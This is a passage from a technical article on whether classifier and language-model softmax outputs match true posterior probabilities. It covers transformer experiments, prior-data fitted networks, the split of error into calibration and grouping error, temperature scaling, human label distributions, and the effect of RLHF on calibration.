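Hidden Markov processes are a harder case. A hidden state changes at random at every step and emits a visible symbol. The exact update moves the current state probabilities forward one step, multiplies each by the chance that its state would emit the new symbol, and rescales them to sum to one. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 20 steps, each from a new process. The entropy error was 0.000075 bits at 20 steps, 0.0125 bits at 30 and 0.029 bits at 50. These figures are less certain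 than those for the mapping task, because the paper describes the network's target sometimes as the hidden state and sometimes as the next symbol. The rise in error beyond 20 steps is unsurprising, though, because the proofs don't cover lengths absent from training.

Errors can also appear early in a sequence. *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025) compared transformers of four sizes with the exact predictor on sequences from many hidden Markov processes. The transformers matched it at the very start, moved away from it after a few symbols, then slowly approached it again, so the gap was largest when there was still little evidence of which process was producing the sequence.

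Some researchers have also looked for the exact probabilities inside the network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states and found that a linear function of its internal activations closely reproduced the exact probabilities of those states. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the same structure appears in recurrent networks. This helps explain how a network could produce correct outputs, but the outputs still need to be checked directly.

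### When training does not find the posterior

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the mapping task harder by adding a second kind of mapping. The mapping of 16 symbols is equally likely to be a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. Three pairs that fit one rotation raise its probability to 0.995, because an arbitrary mapping would match that rotation on the second and third pairs only by coincidence, with a probability of 1/15 × 1/14.

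When the symbols were ordinary numbers, a small transformer's average entropy error was 0.12 bits, and a larger one's was 0.005 bits. In another version, the program relabelled the symbols at random for each sequence and put a key to the labels at the start. The exact posterior is just as easy to calculate in this version, but the error was 1.28 bits. A model with more than a hundred times as many parameters (316 million) still had an error of 1.17 bits, and training a mid-sized model for much longer did not help.

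The failing networks learned to rule out used outputs but not to recognise rotations. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the exact probability of the next output under that rotation is 0.996, but a network that only rules out used outputs gives it 1/13, or about 0.08. That network's softmax outputs still sum to one, and its training loss is strictly proper.

Dalal and colleagues traced the problem to combining key reading with arithmetic. A transformer trained only to read the key reached 100% accuracy, and transformers could learn the arithmetic when labels kept the same meaning across sequences. A transformer trained to do both reached only 18.6%, even when told the rotation. Relabelling that swapped symbols in pairs was not a problem, with an error of 0.009 bits, because recognising the swaps requires only matching symbols. The failure is therefore specific to this combination of task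 and training method, and it doesn't rule out that a transformer could represent the posterior.

On the same kind of task, general-purpose language models had errors roughly 55 times larger relative to the exact answers. Dalal and colleagues could see only a few of these models' token probabilities or small samples of their answers, so they treat this figure as a rough indication.

### A correct answer for the wrong prior

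In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) show how closely a transformer's outputs follow the prior behind its training data. They trained one transformer on sequences of coin tosses where the chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and another where it could be anything from 0 to 1. After five heads in a row, the exact probability of another head is 0.80 under the first prior and 0.86 under the second. Over 256 tosses of coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the exact predictors.

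On harder processes, network size mattered. In one, each symbol stood for a pair of independent items, and the table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the exact predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that already knew the process. The excess was about 0.14 bits for two-layer transformers and 0.040 bits for eight-layer ones with more training.

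They then tested transformers on processes outside the training family. One transformer had learned to treat each symbol as a fixed pair of independent items, and they scrambled the symbols so that this was no longer true. After 1,024 symbols, its loss was 2.309 bits above the best possible. The exact predictor with the same prior did almost as badly, at 2.299 bits. More symbols would not help much, because the prior gives zero probability to the process producing them.

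For the scrambled symbols, the network's excess loss over the exact predictor no longer equals its average KL divergence from that predictor, so the network and the predictor could have the same loss and still disagree about individual symbols. Feder and Urbanke also caution that matching losses don't show that the network calculates a posterior internally.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Prior-data fitted networks apply the same idea to ordinary prediction problems. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced them as a fast way to approximate the posterior predictive for any prior from which one can draw data. A programmer chooses a prior over processes, draws a process, and simulates a small labelled data set from it. The transformer receives the data set D and a new input x, and training minimises −log q(y|x,D) over many such data sets. By the usual argument, the minimum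 is at

q(y|x,D) = p(y|x,D)

which is the posterior predictive. A standard classifier's softmax leaves out the averaging over processes, but here it is the target of training.

The user doesn't retrain the network. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) describes passing a real training set and some new inputs to the fixed network, which returns its predictions in a single pass.

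For a numerical outcome, the softmax can give probabilities for narrow ranges, or bins. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, study this design for Gaussian process regression, where the exact posterior predictive is a normal distribution with a known formula. They construct a transformer whose layers iteratively calculate the mean and variance, with an error that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. A final network then converts these into probabilities for the bins. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, and in simulations with trained networks, more layers and finer bins also reduced the error. On a set of house prices, the trained network's predictions were close to those of a Gaussian process except where there were no houses nearby.

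Agarwal and colleagues measured the gap between a transformer's predictions and the exact probabilities on a similar problem. The transformer saw six noisy examples of a linear relation with three unknown weights, then assigned probabilities to 41 bins for the next value. The KL divergence was 0.034 nats, about forty times that in the mapping task but much smaller than the 0.22 nats of a feedforward network of matched size.

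The target can differ slightly from what a user expects, because x may contain information about which process generated the data. Suppose two processes are equally plausible given the labelled data, and they put the probability of class 1 for a new input at 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6. But if the first process is three times as likely as the second to generate such an input, the weights become 3/4 and 1/4, and the average is 0.75. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) shows that, for typical inputs, this difference disappears once the labelled data have identified the process.

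The network's outputs can be exact for data sets drawn from the programmer's simulator, but real data, such as a hospital's records, did not come from that simulator, and its prior may not suit them. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) points out that the simulated data sets give the network an implicit prior for any quantity a user might estimate, and that a mismatch with the real process can systematically distort the answers. In that paper, the distortion affects estimates of a treatment's effect when the patients who received the treatment differ from those who did not.

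## Real data, where the true probabilities are unknown

As Grefsrud and colleagues point out, nobody can verify by observation that a classifier's outputs equal the long-run class frequencies at every input. Researchers can still use labels to show that a set of outputs is wrong, and to find which of two classifiers is closer to the posterior.

### Checks that need only labels

The simplest check compares the average output for each class with how often the class occurs. A finer check groups inputs with similar predictions and makes the comparison within each group. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs. For 600 of them, its average confidence in the chosen class is 0.95, and it is right 540 times (90%). For the other 400, its average confidence is 0.60, and it is right 260 times (65%). Overall, the average confidence of 0.81 is close to the accuracy of 0.80, but confidence is 0.05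 too high in the first group and 0.05 too low in the second. Expected calibration error is the average of the groups' absolute gaps, weighted by group size, which here is 0.05.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues distinguish three versions of calibration for more than two classes. The strictest groups inputs by the whole list of outputs, a weaker one treats each class separately, and the weakest uses only the class with the highest output. Studies of ImageNet mostly use the weakest because 50 test images per class are too few for the others. If a classifier gives chicken 0.69, cat 0.21 and dog 0.10, the weakest version tests only the 0.69. The cat and dog outputs could be swapped for every photograph and the test would not detect it.

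Log loss and the Brier score respond to every kind of error, but they also include the unpredictability of the labels. That part is the same for all classifiers given the same inputs, so it cancels out in a comparison between two of them. The one with the lower expected log loss has the lower average KL divergence from the posterior. Ferrer and Ramos therefore recommend using losses like these to choose between classifiers, and using calibration measures only to diagnose faults during development.

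The outputs are not the posterior if the averages don't match, if a group is miscalibrated, or if another classifier reaches a lower expected loss from the same inputs, provided that the gap exceeds sampling error and the test labels come from the process in question. Passing all of these checks does not show that the outputs are the posterior, because a better classifier may not exist yet.

### Calibration error and grouping error

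The squared error between a classifier's output and the true posterior splits into two parts, and a tester can use labels to measure one of them but mostly not the other. With two classes, let p be the true probability of class 1 for an input and q the classifier's output. Let c be the average of p over all the inputs that receive the same output q. A tester with enough labels can measure c, because it is the fraction of those inputs that belong to class 1.

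Writing p − q as (p − c) + (c − q), squaring it and averaging over the inputs gives

average (p − q)² = average (c − q)² + average (p − c)² + 2 × average (p − c)(c − q)

Among inputs with the same output, c − q is constant and p − c averages zero, so the last term vanishes. This leaves

average (p − q)² = calibration error + grouping error

The calibration error, the average of (c − q)², measures how far each output q is from c, the frequency of class 1 among the inputs that receive that output. The grouping error, the average of (p − c)², measures how much the true probability p varies among inputs with the same output. The KL divergence also splits into a calibration term and a grouping term.

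In the earlier example, a classifier reports 1/2 for every input, while the true probability is 1/4 for half the inputs and 3/4 for the rest. The average true probability c is 1/2, which equals the reported value, so the calibration error is 0. Every true probability is 1/4 away from c, so the grouping error is (1/4)² = 0.0625. The table compares this process with two others for which the same classifier is also perfectly calibrated.

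| True probabilities of class 1 | Calibration error | Grouping error | Average p(1 − p) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/4 for half, 3/4 for half | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 0 for half, 1 for half | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Someone who sees only outputs and labels would get the same results in all three cases, even though the classifier's outputs equal the true probabilities in the first case and are off by 0.5 on every input in the last.

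### Estimating the grouping error

Telling these cases apart requires looking at the inputs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide inputs with similar outputs into regions according to their features. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.70 for a set of inputs, and 70% of them belong to class 1. If that share is 60% in one half of the set and 80% in the other, the grouping error at that output is at least 0.1², or 0.01.

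The result is a lower bound because true probabilities can also vary within each region. In the 1/4 and 3/4 example, the bound would be the full 0.0625 if the inputs were divided by group and zero if they were divided at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues choose the regions by applying a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, to the network's last internal layer. They fit the tree on half of the data and measure the frequencies on the other half.

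Two corrections keep the estimate of grouping error from being too high. The first accounts for chance differences in frequency between regions. With 30 labels in each of many regions and a true probability of 0.70 everywhere, chance alone would produce an apparent grouping error of about 0.007. The second accounts for the spread added by putting slightly different outputs into one bin, since their true frequencies probably differ. In a simulation with a known grouping error, the corrected estimate was close to the true value when the regions were small enough.

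They applied the method to 15 networks trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping error on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in forms such as paintings, toys and tattoos. ConvNeXt Tiny was still strongly overconfident for some kinds of image and underconfident for others after a correction had made it calibrated overall. They found little or no grouping error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that judged the topics of questions had grouping error on topics absent from its training, but they found no evidence of it on familiar topics.

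These results show that softmax outputs are not true posterior probabilities for the unfamiliar inputs. The evidence that they are for the familiar inputs is encouraging but weaker, because the estimate can miss grouping error and, for the image networks, covered only the highest output.

### Why training can produce calibration without the posterior

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, explain how a network can be calibrated even when its outputs are far from the true posterior. They prove that a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when replacing each output with a number that depends only on that output cannot lower a strictly proper loss.

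If 60% of the inputs with output 0.70 belong to class 1, replacing 0.70 with 0.60 lowers the expected loss. If no such replacement lowers the loss, each output already equals the frequency of class 1 among the inputs that receive it. But an adjustment changes all inputs with the same output in the same way, so it can't reduce grouping error. In the example with true probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, no adjustment improves the classifier that always reports 1/2, although that probability is wrong for every input.

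This is a much weaker condition than reaching the minimum of the loss. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large networks often meet it approximately, because a few extra layers could make any smooth adjustment, and training would probably have made such an easy improvement already. Their argument is heuristic, and because it concerns the expected loss, it doesn't cover a network that has memorised a small training set.

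Simple models may be unable to make the adjustment. In their counterexample, the two classes are equally common, and x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for class 0 and between −1 and 3 for class 1. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three levels. Just below x = 1, the best curve gives about 0.81, while the true probability is 0.5.

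A classifier that always reports 1/2 would be perfectly calibrated here, but its mean squared error from the posterior would be 0.125, all of it grouping error. The logistic curve gives every x a different output, so it has no grouping error, only a calibration error of about 0.022. The logistic curve is therefore much closer to the posterior even though it is miscalibrated, which supports Ferrer and Ramos's advice not to choose classifiers by calibration.

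### Image classifiers since 2017

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the accurate deep networks of the time were overconfident, while a small older network was much better calibrated. Making networks deeper or wider worsened calibration, as did penalizing large weights less. In one training run on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss rose, which means the network's probability estimates got worse even as it classified more images correctly.

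Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single temperature T. The user chooses the T that minimises the log loss on labelled examples kept out of training.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) compared 180 models and found that accurate models are not necessarily overconfident. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses the convolutions of earlier image networks, were both accurate and well calibrated. More pretraining data did not explain their good calibration. For one family of convolutional networks, a 300-fold increase in pretraining data improved accuracy but barely changed the calibration error after temperature scaling.

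Some newer networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the vision transformer they tested (86.2% against 81.8%), but its calibration error was more than twice as large.

| Network and data | Source | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
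|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Guo and colleagues | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | Guo and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | Hekler and colleagues | 0.094 | 0.016 |

(The two studies form their bins differently, so small differences between them mean little.)

Label smoothing, which lowers the outputs even for clear photographs, could account for part of the underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues compared finished networks, which differ in many ways, so their results can't isolate the cause. The ImageNet results also didn't carry over to four sets of medical images, on which convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new.

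These raw outputs all fail the calibration test, so none of them can be the exact posterior for the test labels. After temperature scaling, the calibration gaps are small, but the grouping error could be any size.

### What temperature scaling cannot repair

Temperature scaling is an adjustment in Błasiok and colleagues' sense, so inputs that had identical lists of outputs before scaling also have identical lists afterwards, and the grouping error stays the same.

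Suppose a network gives class 1 a probability of 0.90 for two equally large groups, and the true probabilities are 0.99 and 0.61. A temperature of about 1.6 calibrates the network by lowering its output to 0.80, the average of the true probabilities. This removes a squared calibration error of 0.01 but leaves a squared grouping error of 0.036. The absolute error for the first group grows from 0.09 to 0.19.

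Corrections more flexible than a single temperature need more labelled examples. Guo and colleagues tried a correction that mixes all the logits with a full matrix of weights. On CIFAR-100, this correction raised the ResNet's calibration error from 0.165 to 0.255 because it overfitted the 5,000 validation images.

The right temperature also depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues chose temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions. As corruption increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the newer networks, which were underconfident without temperature scaling, became better calibrated without it. Scaling had already removed EVA's underconfidence, and at the most severe corruption level, EVA's calibration error was 0.034 higher with scaling than without it.

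The temperature is essential for models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which classify a photograph by how similar it is to each class's description, because these similarities differ very little. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 give softmax outputs of 0.52 and 0.48 at T = 1, but 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 0.05. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets the temperature without labels by matching the outputs to those of an ordinary classifier. Ordinary classifiers tend to be somewhat overconfident on unfamiliar data, so the matched outputs can be overconfident too.

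### Repeated human labels

If many people label the same photograph, the fractions choosing each class give probabilities for that photograph without grouping it with others. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected such labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Their data set, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image. If the true fraction for a class is 0.80, the fraction among 51 people has a standard error of about 0.06.

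These labels let us measure grouping error directly. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) considers an ideal predictor that is given the class most people chose for each image and outputs the average human answers for that class. It always picks the majority label and is calibrated by construction. Its outputs are still 0.095 nats from the human fractions on average, partly because some cats look much more like dogs than others do. Sampling noise also contributes, adding roughly 0.01 nats for each extra class that people plausibly choose. The best network trained in the paper was 0.62 nats from the human fractions, but it was also only 76.5% accurate.

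How the labels were collected affects the fractions. Peterson and colleagues chose 32 by 32 pixel images because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. They also asked participants to answer as quickly and accurately as possible. The original CIFAR-10 labels came mostly from searching the internet for each class name, when the images were still full size.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* attributes the contradiction mentioned earlier, where a vision transformer's error rate was below the estimated Bayes error, to this difference. The Bayes error was estimated from the human fractions, while the transformer's error rate was measured against the original labels. That rate was 0.05% with the ten classes merged into animals and vehicles. Having only about 50 judgments per image can't explain the contradiction,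 because small samples make the estimated Bayes error too low on average. The two labelling procedures must therefore have different posteriors.

Even for the same set of judgments, the correct probability depends on how they are combined into a label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) distinguishes between predicting a random annotator's answer, the majority vote and the full distribution of answers. Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would label a sentence "joy" and the rest "surprise". The probability of "joy" is 0.70 if one random annotator chooses the label, 0.84 if the majority of five chooses it and over 0.99 if the majority of 51 does.

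*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports new labels for 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and finds problems with the original labels. About 40% of the images contain objects from more than one class, and about 5% match no class at all. For a photograph of a balloon above a minivan, a softmax can't give both classes a probability near 1. Its output for "balloon" is trained to estimate the chance that the labelling procedure would record "balloon" as the single label, not the chance that a balloon is present.

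New labels also depend on the annotation procedure. The annotators for those 625 classes saw a model's 20 most likely classes, which the paper acknowledges could bias them. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project whose annotators first had to label every visible object. The rule changed after they began finding socks and car wheels that could be recognised only from context.

Wrong labels can make a good classifier look overconfident. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, have a wrong label, though part of this estimate relies on a single volunteer. A classifier that identified every object correctly with a confidence of 0.95 would appear to be right only about 64% of the time. Choosing images because classifiers fail on them also distorts the test. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.90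 and a tester keeps only the cases where it didn't happen, a forecaster who correctly gave it a probability of 0.90 will look badly overconfident.

Agreement between groups of people is only limited evidence that their probabilities are accurate. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared crowd-based probabilities with three experts' judgments and found broad agreement on which objects were clear, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. But the typical rating for clear cases was only 0.75 to 0.85, so we can't use this comparison to distinguish a true probability of 0.85 from one of 0.99.

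### Is the label of a photograph uncertain?

One can object that human disagreement has nothing to do with chance in the world. *Deep Probability Estimation* takes this view of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because a picture either shows a cat or it doesn't, so the probabilities describe only the network's confidence in its answer. Rain and cancer survival do involve chance, since two patients with identical scans can have different outcomes.

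For most clear photographs, the fraction of CIFAR-10H participants who chose a label is not the probability that the label is correct. If 10% of people call a cat a dog, the animal does not have a 10% chance of being a dog, because some of those people were careless and others could not make out the image. The fractions are still a valid posterior for what a randomly chosen participant will answer. A network trained on the original labels need not match them, so a mismatch with CIFAR-10H does not disprove that the network's outputs are posterior class probabilities.

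The objection is weaker for blurred or tiny images. Shrinking a photograph discards information, so a cat and a dog can end up looking almost the same. The true posterior probability of "cat" given the small image may then be 0.7, even though the photographer knew which animal it was. Peterson and colleagues also found that training on the fraction of people who chose each class, instead of on single labels, reduced the log loss on other CIFAR-10 images from 0.7 to 0.5. This suggests that people's disagreement contains some information about the original classes, although softer targets may account for part of the gain by reducing overconfidence.

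If every true probability is 0 or 1, as the objection holds, the posterior reading is easier to test, because p(1 − p) is always zero and the Brier score is exactly the squared error from the posterior. For example, a calibrated two-class classifier that reports 0.90 for its chosen class on every image has a squared error of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, all of it grouping error. On this view, any classifier that makes mistakes or reports intermediate probabilities is not giving the true posterior. The 0.90 in this example may still be a reasonable degree of belief given limited training data, which is closer to a posterior predictive probability.

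### Language models

Before fine-tuning, a language model's softmax is trained to estimate the posterior probability of each possible next token, given the text so far, in text from the same source as its training data. After "The capital of Australia is", the correct probability for "Sydney" reflects how often writers get the capital wrong. Some of the probability also belongs to continuations such as "a planned city". Even a perfect next-token posterior therefore need not equal the probability that an answer is true.

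The two are closer when the prompt looks like an exam with an answer key. Testers often ask multiple-choice questions and compare the rescaled softmax outputs for the tokens A, B, C and D with the correct answers. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found these probabilities close to calibrated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and clearly less calibrated afterwards. Błasiok and colleagues think good calibration is plausible after pre-training because many language models see each training text only once, which keeps the training loss close to the expected loss.

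*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier research, states that reinforcement learning from human feedback consistently degrades calibration. This form of post-training rewards answers that people prefer. A simple calculation shows why it could have that effect. Suppose answer A is correct with probability p, the model chooses A with probability q, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is

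qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

which is a straight line in q. If p is above one half, the reward is highest at q = 1, so this training pushes a justified 0.80 toward certainty.

In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the new probabilities to the original ones, and the original model gave A exactly p, the best log-odds are

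log[p/(1 − p)] + (2p − 1)/β

With β = 0.2, a true probability of 0.60 becomes 0.80, and one of 0.80 becomes 0.99. In this simplified case, a temperature a little above 3 would nearly restore both numbers. Real rewards also depend on style, length and what people like, so the distortion may be less regular.

There is less evidence on current models, partly because outsiders can see few of the token probabilities of many commercial models. The first-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B failed the negation test described earlier. Fitting a temperature to labelled questions of one type could improve the probabilities' average calibration on that type, but it would still adjust a well-founded 0.8 and an unfounded 0.8 in the same way.
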